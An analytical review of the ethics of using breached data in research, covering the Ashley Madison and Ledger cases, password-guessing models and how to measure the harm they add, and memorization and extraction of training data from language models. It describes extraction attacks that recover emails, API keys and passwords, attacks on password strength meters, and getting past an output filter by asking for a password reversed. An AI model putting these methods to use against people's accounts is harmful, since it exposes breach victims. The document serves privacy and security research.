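Researchers made the opposite choice with data from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking extramarital affairs, which hackers released in August 2015. The records included names, sexual orientations, payment histories and more than 30 million email addresses. According to the Labor Dynamics Institute's *Sex, Lies, and Data*, many users got divorced, some lost their jobs, and there were confirmed reports of self-harm. Waldek and colleagues add that some people went to prison in countries that ban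 homosexuality.

Research Whisperer, a blog about academic research, found five papers that used the data:

| Researchers | What they did | How they justified it |
|---|---|---|
| Grieser, Li and Simonov | Compared companies' share of staff in the data with corporate fraud | Anonymized, aggregate and publicly available data; exemption from board review |
| Griffin, Kruger and Maturana | Looked for chief executives and finance chiefs, and compared the results with corporate infractions | Lawyers thought the use permissible |
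| Chohaney and Panozzo | Grouped users by US metropolitan area | Care with privacy; no identifiable results |
| Chen, Xia and Zhang | Compared companies' share of staff in the data with their financing costs | No discussion of ethics |
| Arfer and Jones | Compared membership with voter registration records | The harm was done; exemption from board review |

The justifications suit some of these designs better than others. Grouping users by city reveals nothing new about any particular user. Griffin and colleagues had to pick out individual executives, and Arfer and Jones had to connect people's membership with their politics, even if neither paper named anyone. Both studies made further use of people's private lives, which needs more justification than the fact that the data was already out. The lawyers advised on whether the researchers were allowed to use the data, not on whether the executives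 would have agreed.

The exemptions are more worrying. Arfer explained that a UCLA board had certified the study as exempt because it involved no new data collection and no interaction with subjects. The board apparently still examined the study closely, with a full committee review and much discussion with a lawyer. But when the data is breached, exempting studies on these grounds removes a board's protection where it matters most, because researchers who never interact with their subjects also never ask for their consent.

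### Writing to the victims

At least one research team did contact the people in a breach. In 2020, someone posted the names, postal addresses, email addresses and phone numbers of about 272,000 customers of Ledger, which makes devices for storing the keys to cryptocurrency. In *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach*, Abramova and Böhme (2023) studied what happened to these customers afterwards. They downloaded the data, erased everything except the email addresses, and kept those on a flash drive in a safe. With approval from their ethics board, they sent about 31,600 invitations to a survey.

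The first page of the survey asked for consent. Of the 193 people who reached it, 186 agreed and 7 declined, and the final analysis used 104 responses. These people received information, had a real choice and could stop at any point, but they had not consented to receiving the email that invited them. Abramova and Böhme were open about this and relied on the public interest rather than consent as their legal ground for using the addresses.

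Kohno and colleagues' objection applies directly here, since the researchers had to use stolen data to ask. The invitations also resembled scams and phishing messages, which were among the most common problems that respondents reported. Some recipients tried to check that the lead researcher was real, by phoning or by emailing other university staff. Gmail's filters marked the first batch as spam, so the researchers adjusted the messages and continued.

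They received 6 requests to erase an address and 11 objections to its use. These were a tiny share of 31,600, but that does not show that everyone else approved. Many may never have seen the message, and people who distrust unexpected email are unlikely to answer it, even to object.

The survey produced information that would have been hard to get otherwise. Two respondents had received tampered devices in parcels that appeared to come from Ledger, and 30 were at least moderately concerned about their physical safety. The researchers might have avoided using the addresses by recruiting volunteers from an online forum where victims were already discussing the breach. But they would have been less sure that respondents were victims, and would have heard mainly from people upset enough to join a forum. It is debatable whether avoiding those problems justified 31,600 unsolicited emails, but one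 short message that people can ignore seems a fairly small imposition. The emails also gave some victims a chance to object, which the Ashley Madison studies did not.

### When the subjects may be dangerous

Asking for consent could have harmed both users and researchers when Waldek and colleagues studied far-right extremists through hacked data from Iron March and Gab, including more than 40 million Gab posts. The researchers would have had to identify the users, which would itself have invaded their privacy. Some users had perhaps left the movement, and a letter about their old posts could have caused shame or fear, or even drawn them back in. Others might have harassed the researchers. The ethics board waived the consent requirement.

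In return, the researchers promised to replace usernames with codes, to study patterns instead of individuals, and to avoid quoting posts. If they had to quote one, they would redact or paraphrase it so that nobody could easily trace it to its author. They would still tell the police about any specific threat to public safety.

Waldek and colleagues also say that the users would probably refuse consent, because they would correctly see the research as harmful to their aims. The prediction is reasonable, but it counts against presumed consent. If the study is justified, it is because the public interest outweighs the users' likely refusal, and it is better to say so than to suggest that consent was merely impractical.

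Wrongdoers have a weaker claim to refuse a study of their wrongdoing, but they still have a claim to be protected from harm. Someone who uses a forum to plan violence, for example, has little claim to stop others from studying those plans. Criminologists accept something similar when they observe illegal markets covertly, since sellers who knew about the study might behave differently. But the person planning violence still has a claim not to have unrelated details exposed, such as a medical condition, and not to be punished without a fair trial.

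A hacked database also does not separate the guilty from the innocent. An extremist forum's users might include teenagers who posted twice and left, or journalists who joined to watch. The case for overriding consent is strongest for people who threaten others, but a researcher usually cannot tell who they are before reading the data, which is a good reason to give everyone in it the same protections at the start. The users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for affairs, are a different case. Many people think adultery is wrong, but it mainly wrongs a spouse, and it is hard to see why it would give an economist a right to someone's records.

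### Privacy in context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy does not depend on consent alone. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that every setting has norms about what information people may gather there and how they may pass it on. A use of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) gives the example of a physician, who may share a patient's symptoms with another doctor to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes the theory as perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, and notes that it can explain how people keep privacy interests even in public.

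This theory explains the Patreon case better than consent does. Artists put up project pages for strangers to look at, so a researcher who reads them is close to the audience the artists expected. They sent private messages to particular people, and no norm of the site allowed anyone else to read those messages. The theory also addresses terms of service that nobody reads. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argued that clearer policies would not fix the problem, because people cannot understand every relevant fact when they agree. Nissenbaum instead proposed rules for each context that limit what websites may collect and share.

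Norms do not settle every case, however. Few websites have an established norm about academics studying stolen copies of their databases, and some norms deserve little respect. Members of an extremist forum may expect one another to keep violent plans secret, but outsiders have no duty to keep them secret.

Pennekamp and colleagues examine a case where people published willingly. Researchers post papers under their own names on arXiv, a public website, and usually have to upload the source files used to typeset them. The site publishes those files too, which surprises many authors. The files can contain deleted paragraphs, private remarks between co-authors, and even passwords. One study of 600,000 submissions found that 27% of the uploaded data was not needed to produce the papers.

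These authors chose to publish, and they granted the site an irrevocable license. They acted voluntarily but often lacked the information that informed consent requires. Pennekamp and colleagues think asking hundreds of thousands of authors for consent is unlikely to be feasible. They recommend that researchers ask whether a use fits the context in which people shared the material, and whether the study needs to inspect the more sensitive parts. They give the example of a leftover comment that reads "we fudged certain numbers." It might be a confession or a joke, and publicizing it could damage the career of a co-author who never saw it.

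People who publish something willingly may still object to how it is used, so publication by a thief is even weaker evidence of consent. The arXiv case also shows how limited a right to withdraw can be. Authors can post a corrected version, but the site normally keeps the old one. They can make an exposed password useless by changing it, but they have no similar remedy for an embarrassing remark.

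### Withdrawing from a trained model

Withdrawal has limits in ordinary research too. Abramova and Böhme's respondents could leave at any time during the survey, but their answers were anonymous, so presumably nobody could have picked out one person's answers later. They knew about the anonymity before they started, whereas someone whose stolen data has gone into a model never had that warning.

A developer who wanted to honor a withdrawal of consent could delete the person's records from its files and leave them out of the next model, but neither step changes a model it has already trained. The developer could also block that model from repeating the records, take it out of use, or try to remove their influence from its parameters, which is technically difficult. If other people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot make them do any of this. Kohno and colleagues' scenario has the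 same problem on a smaller scale. The hackers took the company's model along with the applications, and if the company had trained it on those applications, deleting the files would not remove everything that came from them.

Anonymization can also make it harder to remove someone's records, because the developer has to find them first. The copy of the RockYou list in TensorFlow's catalogue has no names or email addresses, so a developer could not tell which password belonged to a particular former user. A user whose password was "123456" has little reason to want it removed, since hundreds of thousands of others used it too. Someone who built a password from a child's name and birthday has more reason, and could probably find it in the list, but would have to tell the developer the password to have it removed.

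## Password-guessing models and how to measure added harm

Password-guessing models are the clearest case of deliberate training on breached data. Their developers want leaked passwords because few other sources show as well which passwords people actually use. They also publish how many passwords a model can guess, so researchers can estimate how much harm it adds to that already done by the breaches.

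### What the models learn

Most of these models work one character at a time. Training adjusts a model's estimates of which character comes next, given the ones before it. After "passwor", for example, it will give "d" a very high probability. The probability of a whole password is the product of these estimates:

P(password) = P(1st character) × P(2nd, given the 1st) × P(3rd, given the first two) × ...

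An attacker can use a password-guessing model to list likely passwords, including many that were never in its training data. A website can use the same model's estimates to run a strength meter, which tells users how easy their password would be to guess. Password research is therefore hard to sort into attack and defense.

To score a model, researchers set aside part of a leaked list, remove any passwords that also occur in the training part, and count how many of the remaining passwords the model guesses. *PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026) gives this match rate as |G ∩ T| / |T|, where G is the set of different passwords the model guesses and T is the set of different passwords in the test. Because T counts each password once, however many people chose it, a match rate of 20% does not mean that 20% of accounts would open.

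The score also depends on the budget, the number of guesses the model gets. Attackers who have stolen a file of hashes can test guesses on their own computers, and *MoPE* allows up to a trillion guesses in that case. Attackers who have to use a login page get far fewer, typically under 1,000, because websites limit wrong attempts.

### From PassGAN to PassGPT+

Neural networks could already guess passwords well in 2016, when Melicher and colleagues published FLA ("fast, lean, and accurate"), which they built mainly for strength meters. PassGAN appeared a year later and attracted a lot of press attention. Hitaj, Ateniese and colleagues (2017), in *PassGAN*, trained two competing networks on part of the RockYou list. One produced fake passwords and the other tried to tell them from real ones. PassGAN guessed 676,439 of 1,978,367 unseen RockYou passwords, or 34.2%, and 21.9% of about 40.6 million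 unseen passwords from LinkedIn. (The paper's introduction prints higher percentages, which don't match its own counts.)

Rando, Perez-Cruz and Hitaj (2023) trained PassGPT, a language model, on leaked passwords instead of ordinary text. It guessed 41.9% of unseen passwords within a billion guesses, compared with 23.3% for the best model of PassGAN's type.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the test lists, password length limits and numbers of guesses differ. For *MAYA*, Corrias, De Gaspari and colleagues (2025) therefore rebuilt six models and ran them all on the same eight leaked lists, with 500 million guesses each. FLA, the oldest model, guessed the most passwords, averaging 49.21%, compared with 37.21% for PassGPT and 8.85% for PassGAN. On two of the smaller lists, Hashcat, a standard cracking program that applies hand-written rules to known words and passwords,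 beat every neural model except FLA.

Three papers since then report further gains:

- **MoPE** sorts passwords by structure, such as all digits or letters followed by digits, and trains a specialist model for each group. Its developers trained it on samples of 100,000 passwords from lists including RockYou and two Chinese websites. It beat FLA's cracking rate in most tests, by 11.17% on average and by up to 38.80%. It tended to gain most when the training and test passwords came from different languages.
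- **KAPG** looks up popular words while it guesses, so it can try "covid2019" even if its training passwords are older than the pandemic. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *KAPG*, tested it on twelve leaked lists. It beat two older methods by wide margins and a third by a few percent, but only matched FLA.
- **PassGPT+** starts from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that had already learned from web text, and fine-tunes it on about 9.5 million RockYou passwords. It guessed 22.53% of unseen passwords within 100 million guesses, against 19.37% for PassGPT. On a 2020 leak, after the removal of every password that was also in RockYou, it still guessed 17.72%.

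The comparisons behind two of these results have serious gaps. The tests of PassGPT+ leave out FLA, which had beaten PassGPT by 12 percentage points in MAYA, and give no Hashcat score at the largest number of guesses. KAPG's headline margins over older methods assume 10²⁵ guesses. Yang and colleagues estimated KAPG's score at that number statistically. At the speed they report, KAPG would take over 500 billion years to produce that many guesses.

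### Can a general chatbot do it?

A general language model that guessed passwords well would make specialized models less important, since anyone could use it instead. In *When Intelligence Fails* (October 2025), Rehman, Shah and colleagues reported that general models were bad at the task. They invented 20,000 people with names, birthdays and hobbies, and asked three models for ten likely passwords per person. The best model was right for 1.34% of the people. Simple hand-written rules were right for 22% according to the paper's table, or 33% according to its text.

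This is weak evidence about the leading models, even those of 2025, because the three models that Rehman and colleagues tested were small and free, with about a billion parameters or fewer. The people in the test were also invented, so their passwords may not have followed real habits.

General models get better at guessing passwords when developers adapt them. Zou, An and Wang (2025), in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned open models such as Mistral and Llama on leaked data. Given personal details about ordinary users, their system guessed between 12.54% and 31.63% of the users' passwords within 100 guesses. Zou and colleagues consider unadapted models such as ChatGPT-4o limited at this task because they lack specialized training.

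There seems to be no published test of 2026's leading models on the same task, so the October 2025 result is not good evidence that they would fail. A model that can write and run software could also help an unskilled person use existing cracking programs. This may be a bigger concern than a chatbot's own guesses, and a test limited to ten guesses would not measure it.

### Added harm as a difference

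The harm that a model adds is the difference between two situations:

added harm = harm with the dump, existing tools and the new model − harm with only the dump and existing tools

The added harm of releasing a password-guessing model could be the number of accounts that attackers break into in a year with the model released, minus the number they would break into without the release. Both totals should cover all accounts, including those that better strength meters protect, so that the difference includes defenders' gains. If the difference is negative, releasing the model leaves people safer overall.

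A model's match rate overstates the harm it adds, because existing tools would have guessed many of the same passwords. Hitaj and colleagues came closer to measuring added harm by combining PassGAN's guesses with Hashcat's, which matched 51% to 73% more passwords than Hashcat alone. But FLA was already available, so Hashcat alone was too weak a baseline. Corrias and colleagues found that FLA guessed most of the passwords that the other five models guessed. On two of the password lists, adding all five to FLA raised the match rate by only about one percentage point, although the gain was larger on RockYou and LinkedIn.

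On RockYou, KAPG and five other tools together cracked 177,563 test passwords. Only 285 of these were cracked by both KAPG and FLA but by no other tool, and an attacker with FLA could have cracked those without KAPG.

A model that cracks no new passwords can still add harm by making cracking faster. Yang and colleagues report that FLA took more than 28 hours to train and produced about 3,600 guesses a second, while KAPG took about a minute to train and produced about 588,000 guesses a second. This speed matters most when the stolen passwords are stored with a fast hash. If the site used a deliberately slow hash, checking each guess takes longer than producing it, so producing guesses faster helps much less.

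### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers steal the hashed passwords of a million accounts over a year. They can crack 600,000 of them with old dumps and existing tools, and a new model would let them crack another 10,000. If websites had the model before the thefts, they could use it to warn users about weak passwords and block the worst ones, which would save 4,000 accounts that existing password-strength meters would have missed.

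| Who gets the model | Extra accounts cracked | Accounts saved | Added harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 4,000 | +6,000 |
| Everyone, but attackers already have an equally good tool | 0 | 4,000 | −4,000 |
| Only researchers and websites that pass a check | 0 | 3,000 | −3,000 |
| Nobody, but everyone can use a strength meter based on it | 1,000 | 4,000 | −3,000 |

The same model is harmful in the first case and helpful in the others. Restricting access protects fewer accounts, since some small websites would never apply for it. A public meter helps attackers a little because they can use it to rank their guesses.

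Restricted access also fails if somebody leaks the model. If the probability of a leak is p, and a leak gives attackers the full 10,000 accounts, the expected added harm is −3,000 + 10,000p. Restricted access is therefore better than no release only if p is below 30%. Real numbers would give a different threshold, but anyone who proposes restricted access needs some estimate of p.

The second row applies the "attackers already have it" argument from password research. The argument works here only on the assumption that every relevant attacker already has an equally good tool. If half of the extra 10,000 cracks would come from people without one, the added harm is 5,000 − 4,000, or +1,000. Releasing a model in a form that beginners can run makes such cracks more likely.

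Counting one account per password probably understates both the harm that cracked passwords cause and the harm that password meters prevent. Li and Wang (2026), in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, cite research in which 20% to 59% of users reused an existing password unchanged and 21% to 33% changed one slightly. A password cracked from an abandoned gaming site may therefore also open the user's email, and a meter that prevents the crack protects both accounts.

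The total also does not show who gains and who loses. The 4,000 people whose accounts are saved use websites that adopted the better meter, while the 10,000 may use websites that did not. Someone who judges by rights would also object that the people in the training data never agreed to this use of their data. The calculation does not settle that objection, and it leaves out any training passwords that the model might reproduce.

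### Holding data and releasing a product

Holding stolen data does not distinguish Have I Been Pwned, a protective service, from LeakedSource, a criminal one, because both had to hold it to work. Thomas and colleagues approve of Have I Been Pwned because it reveals personal information from a leak only after the person asking has proved control of the email address concerned. It also warns people if their data leaks later, and uses the data for nothing else.

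LeakedSource added harm by selling hashes and cracked passwords, which saved criminals the trouble of finding and cracking the data themselves. Have I Been Pwned gives criminals very little, while its users learn which passwords to change. If holding stolen data were always wrong, both services would be wrong, which seems too strict.

Holding the data is still risky in itself, because the holder can be hacked or careless, as Vibetech was. Encryption and prompt deletion reduce that risk, but they don't make a harmful product any safer. A researcher could lock away the RockYou list, which would protect nobody because copies are widely available, and then publish a model that cracks passwords better than any existing tool.

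A strength meter resembles Have I Been Pwned, since it tells users something about a password they already know. Ordinary guessing models are harder to place because they produce likely passwords but don't connect them to anybody. Targeted models come closest to LeakedSource, because they use information about a particular person to guess that person's password.

MoPE has a targeted version, trained to guess a person's password on one website from their password on another. Its developers matched the passwords by email address. Within 1,000 guesses, it found the second password for 17.45% of accounts in one test, against 16.79% for PassBERT, the best earlier model. With ten guesses, it did slightly worse than PassBERT, 10.72% against 11.15%. The added harm over PassBERT therefore looks small, but both models can suggest a password that has never been leaked for someone whose old password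 was leaked, which LeakedSource could not do.

### What the papers say about ethics and release

Rando and colleagues dealt with the ethics of PassGPT's data in a footnote, and released their code and trained models. Corrias and colleagues made MAYA's code and data public and say they do not intend them for malicious use. Yang and colleagues write that KAPG's data came from public sources that other researchers widely use, and that they are committed to preventing leaks and secondary harm. These statements mainly concern the data or the researchers' intentions, which do not determine what other people can do with the model.

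MoPE's developers took more care over release. They withhold their trained models and datasets because these could help criminals, and plan to publish only part of the code. The claim in their ethics section that they collected no personally identifiable information is less convincing, because the targeted version depended on email addresses. They may mean that they gathered nothing beyond the existing dumps, or kept no addresses afterwards, but linking one person's passwords across websites uses personal information either way.

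Withholding a trained model protects people only if it is hard to train another. Anand and colleagues trained PassGPT+ in 30 hours on a single consumer graphics card, and the RockYou list is free. Anyone with their code, a suitable computer and some skill could have a similar model within days. For models this small, publishing complete code is nearly the same as publishing the model, although it still deters people who can only run finished software. MoPE's partial release makes copying harder, but it also makes it harder for other researchers to check the results.

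Anand and colleagues acknowledge that PassGPT+ could help attackers, but give three reasons why the risk is limited. They say the work creates no new ability to attack any specific group of users, because the datasets were already public. They tested only on plaintext passwords and built nothing for cracking hashes. They also license the code for academic research aimed at defense.

These reasons are weak. The model guessed passwords from a 2020 leak that were not in RockYou, so using public training data does not limit whose passwords it can guess. Attackers already have programs that hash guesses and compare them with a stolen file. Criminals are unlikely to obey a software license. A better argument would be that PassGPT+ adds little to what FLA already lets attackers do, but the paper has no comparison with FLA that could support it.

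### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Anand and colleagues believe that research like theirs does more good than harm, because it gives defenders a realistic picture of the threat. The best evidence that such research helps defenders comes from the strength meters built on KAPG and MoPE. Yang and colleagues compared each meter's ranking of passwords with the passwords' actual frequency, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Their meter scored 0.53, against 0.39 for FLA and 0.47 for the best of the others. It also responded in under a millisecond, while FLA took about a tenth of a second. KAPG only matched FLA at cracking, so in this case defenders apparently gained more accuracy than attackers did.

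MoPE's meter also makes fewer errors of the most dangerous kind, rating a weak password as safe. Its developers ran it and an FLA meter on 100,000 passwords leaked from the virtual-pet site Neopets. About 5% of the passwords got a medium rating from FLA but a weak one from MoPE. The comparison takes MoPE's rating as the truth, though, so it cannot by itself prove that MoPE was right each time.

Guessing models may also have uses beyond password meters. Corrias and colleagues suggest that websites could use realistic generated passwords as honeywords, which are fake passwords stored beside the real one so that an attempt to log in with a fake reveals the theft. They also suggest that researchers could study generated passwords instead of real leaks. That would reduce the need for breached data, although someone would still have to train the generator on it.

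But these papers measured how accurately a meter rates passwords, and a more accurate meter protects people only if websites install it and users act on its ratings. Rehman and colleagues mention a study by Bonneau of more than 69 million Yahoo passwords, which found that strength meters had little influence. Blocking weak passwords relies less on persuading users, but websites still have to do it. Yang and colleagues also warn that because their meter keeps learning from new users, attackers could submit large numbers of fake passwords to make it rate weak ones as strong.

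Attackers can benefit from a new model sooner than defenders. One capable group can run it on every hashed file it has already stolen, and a better meter doesn't protect those passwords unless their owners change them. Defenders need thousands of websites to act before the next theft, though each website can protect all of its new users at once. It may not need a new model to do so. In MAYA, FLA guessed 60.47% of test passwords from RockYou when trained on the same site's list, but only 32.28% from 000webhost, a web-hosting company with stricter password rules. The two sites had different users, so the rules may not explain the whole gap, but if they explain even half of it, requiring better passwords would protect far more people than replacing FLA's meter with a slightly more accurate one.

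## Memorization: when a model holds a copy of the breach

A password model that produces a rare password from its training file may be disclosing one that a real person used, whereas a new, plausible password draws on what the model learned about how people choose passwords. Published match rates don't measure how often models reproduce training passwords, because researchers remove those passwords from the test.

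A model memorizes a training example when it stores the example in a form that someone can recover. The example is stored in the model's parameters, not as a copy of the training file. The parameters assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and they give a memorized passage a far higher probability than general knowledge of language would. Extraction is the recovery of memorized text by querying the model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a known 100-token passage of training text and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that most earlier work required an exact match like this. An exact match is too strict a test for a book,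 where one changed word hardly matters, but about right for a password.

Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a particular record was in the training set. It usually reveals less than extraction because the attacker must already have the record. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) calls it the weaker privacy violation, but adds that the US standards agency NIST still counts it as a breach of confidentiality. The harm depends on the breach. Learning that "123456" was in the RockYou list harms nobody, but finding a neighbor's email address in the Ashley Madison file could end a marriage. To learn this from a model, the attacker would also need to know that it had trained on that file.

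A model can also learn general patterns, such as people's habit of putting a birth year after a name, without storing anyone's record. Password-guessing models depend on these patterns, and the remedies for memorization are not designed to stop a model from learning them.

### Repetition, size and rarity

Each training pass over a text adjusts the model's parameters to make that text more probable. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that extraction increases consistently with repetition and model size. Both effects are hard to measure in an ordinary model because a sentence that appears often may also be easy to predict.

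Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by planting the text themselves. They trained pairs of models on the same web data, but added passages to the data for one model in each pair. The passages included invented biographies with names, birthdays, email addresses and random ID strings. They chose at random how often each passage appeared, from never to 256 times. The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The planted text made up less than 0.1% of the training data.

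In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset, 16 copies of a biography were enough for an attacker who knew most of it to infer a missing detail almost every time. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. Wei and colleagues also tested membership inference on the model of the same size trained on 500 billion tokens. They measured the probability that the attack ranks a random training biography above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. The best attack scored 0.57 for biographies that appeared once, 0.69 for four copies, 0.90 for 16 and 1.0 for 64.

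The same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset, so memorization depends on how often a record appears relative to the rest of the data. Llama 3, a commercial-scale model, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and 2,400 copies in a dataset that size is the same rate as 16 copies in 100 billion tokens. But 2,400 isn't necessarily a safe limit, because larger models memorize text after fewer copies and many commercial models have far more than 8 billion parameters.

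Rarity matters because a model can produce a common phrase from general patterns, but it has to store a random string to reproduce it. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* treats complex strings that appear only once as the most vulnerable data, since they often contain the most sensitive information. Hubble's near-chance result for single copies is somewhat reassuring, although Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized.

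Widely copied dumps are a bad case for memorization because copying makes rare strings frequent. *CASH* (2015), a paper on protecting stored passwords, reports that about 11.9 million of RockYou's 14.3 million distinct passwords were each used by only one person. Such a password appears once in a list of the site's accounts, but every extra copy of the list that a crawler collects adds another appearance. People also merge old dumps into bigger ones, which repeats the same lines. The most dangerous lines are probably those with an email address next to the password, because an attacker can prompt the model with the address.

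### What researchers have extracted

Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) describes the best-known early extraction study, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2021. They had the language model GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and looked for passages in which it was unusually confident. Continuing "Mary had a little" with "lamb" reveals nothing, but a model that confidently chooses "wombat" has probably seen a document that repeated that phrase. The researchers recovered hundreds of training passages word for word, including one that gave a person's name, email address, phone and fax numbers, and physical address.

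GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. Companies train chatbots to behave as assistants, but this training did not prevent the same kind of leak in earlier versions of ChatGPT. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used simple, repetitive prompts to make them output training text verbatim.

More recent work has looked at personal details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 times per run with only a blank email header. On average, a run produced 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron emails, which are part of GPT-J's training data. US regulators published these emails while investigating Enron, an energy company, so the people who wrote them, like the victims of a breach, never chose to make them public. The experiment counted only addresses found in the training data, because a model asked for an address nearly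 always writes something that looks like one.

These rates may not apply to other kinds of record. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) studied email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, and it warns against extending its estimates to government ID numbers, financial information or health information.

API keys are closer to what a dump contains. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, fine-tuned three open models on code containing 100 keys from each of five providers. Taking each model's most likely answer recovered an average of 28 to 44 of every 100 keys, and a more elaborate method recovered 35 to 49. The simple method recovered more than half of the Google keys but at most 14 of the 100 OpenAI keys. Fine-tuning on such a small set probably causes much more memorization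 than ordinary training on web text.

Zhao and colleagues then tested three deployed models: Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They report six keys from these models, each of which they found in public code on GitHub. For ethical reasons they did not try the keys, so they could not say whether any still worked. Chance can't explain the matches, because even a key of 32 random characters drawn from only 16 symbols has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Some of the six keys could be dummies from programming tutorials, which would show memorization without exposing anyone's account.

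### Recall or a lucky guess

Passwords are harder to test for memorization than keys because they are short and predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show how easily a short match can be mistaken for memorization. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages from entries dated after its training ended. The model could not have memorized the later passages, so it must have predicted any that it completed correctly.

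| Length the model had to complete | Training passages completed | Rate expected from prediction alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent extractions of 10-token strings could be prediction rather than memorization. Passwords are usually shorter than that, and password models correctly guess many they have never seen. Anand and colleagues argue that PassGPT+ learned general structure rather than specific strings, because it also did well on the 2020 leak. But its match rates don't measure how many training passwords it repeats.

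A researcher could test for memorization by applying Cooper and colleagues' method to passwords. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher trains a model on 10,000 passwords from a dump and withholds another 10,000 from the same dump. Only one person used each password. The two sets have to match in popularity because a training set full of common passwords would be easier to guess even without memorization. Within the same number of guesses, the model produces 2,600 of the training passwords and 2,250 of the withheld ones. The difference of 350, or 3.5% of the training passwords, is evidence of memorization, but it does not show which of the 2,600 the model memorized.

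Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, fine-tuned a small language model on customer-support messages mixed with the first 200 passwords on the RockYou list, and recovered 37 of the passwords. They ran 200 passes over the data to encourage memorization. But the usual RockYou list puts the most popular passwords first, so many models could guess some of them without this training. The study did not check how many the model would have produced before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many of the 37 it recalled rather than guessed.

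The evidence about password strength meters is better. Xu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *On the Account Security Risks Posed by Password Strength Meters*, studied five meters based on models of real passwords. Websites usually run a meter in the user's browser, so an attacker can download it and query it without limit. Xu and colleagues trained a similar model on passwords they held, found the probability above which a password was likely to be in the training data, and applied that threshold to the meter. They estimate that an attacker could identify between 10,000 and 100,000 training passwords with high confidence. Meters based on neural networks resisted the attack best, and those based on a grammar of words, digits and symbols resisted it least.

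Some password models therefore reveal real training passwords. An attacker gains almost nothing from a meter trained on RockYou, because the whole list is free to download. Xu and colleagues mention that an organization could improve a meter's accuracy by training it on its own users' passwords. The attack is more serious in that case, because the meter itself could cause a breach.

### Removing, blocking and unlearning

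Removing duplicates reduces memorization and takes a developer little effort. It works best on exact copies, but the same person can appear in several dumps with the details in a different order. Wei and colleagues trained a model on reworded versions of biographies, and attackers could still recover personal details. At high levels of repetition, attackers who knew only a person's name did better with the reworded versions than with exact copies. Developers may also repeat documents from the best sources on purpose so that a model learns more from them.

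Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive text early in training, because their final model had not memorized biographies that appeared only in the first quarter. This is odd advice for breached data, since a developer who knows which records are sensitive enough to move could usually leave them out.

*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) recommends scanning training data with tools that recognize credentials, so that they can be filtered out. Many API keys are easy to find because they have a fixed length and opening characters. A password can be any word, so a filter has to rely on the surrounding text, such as an email address before it or thousands of similar lines around it. Researchers have found that reducing the risk of memorization for one person's details can increase it for someone else's, so a developer needs to test the new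 model again after filtering.

Output blocking is meant to stop users from seeing memorized text, but it leaves that text in the model. A company can compare each answer with a list of known leaked records, which it can store as hashes to avoid keeping another readable copy. But hashes catch only exact matches, so a user might get around them by asking for a leaked password backwards. Anyone who downloads the model's parameters can run the model without the filter.

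Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. Wei and colleagues tried three methods on their largest model, aiming to remove half of a set of biographies and book passages that each appeared 256 times while keeping the rest. Every method also damaged the text it was supposed to keep. Marinelli and Eckhoff edited the parameters most closely associated with passwords, which cut the number of recoverable passwords from 37 to zero. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia text fell from 40% to 10%. A gentler edit kept accuracy at 32% but left five passwords recoverable.

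An extraction test that retrieves nothing after unlearning does not prove that the record is gone, since a different prompt might still retrieve it. Retraining without the record is more reliable, but it is expensive, and the developer would have to repeat it for later removal requests.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a result, so nobody has to identify the sensitive records first. *Bicycle Attacks Considered Harmful* (2020), a paper on password lengths, gives the example of a site with 12 users that publishes how many people chose each password, but not who chose it. Five users chose "123456". An attacker who knows the passwords of 11 users, four of which are "123456", can work out that the twelfth user chose it too. If the site adds a little random noise to the counts, the attacker can no longer be sure.

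For the formal definition, let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one record. A training procedure A, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. S might be all the models that print a certain password when someone asks for it. Epsilon (ε) limits how many times more likely the record's presence in the data can make that result. If ε were zero, the record would make no difference beyond δ, a tiny allowance for cases where the bound fails.

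To train a model with differential privacy, developers calculate how each example would change the parameters, cap the size of that change, and add random noise to the total. Google used this method for VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

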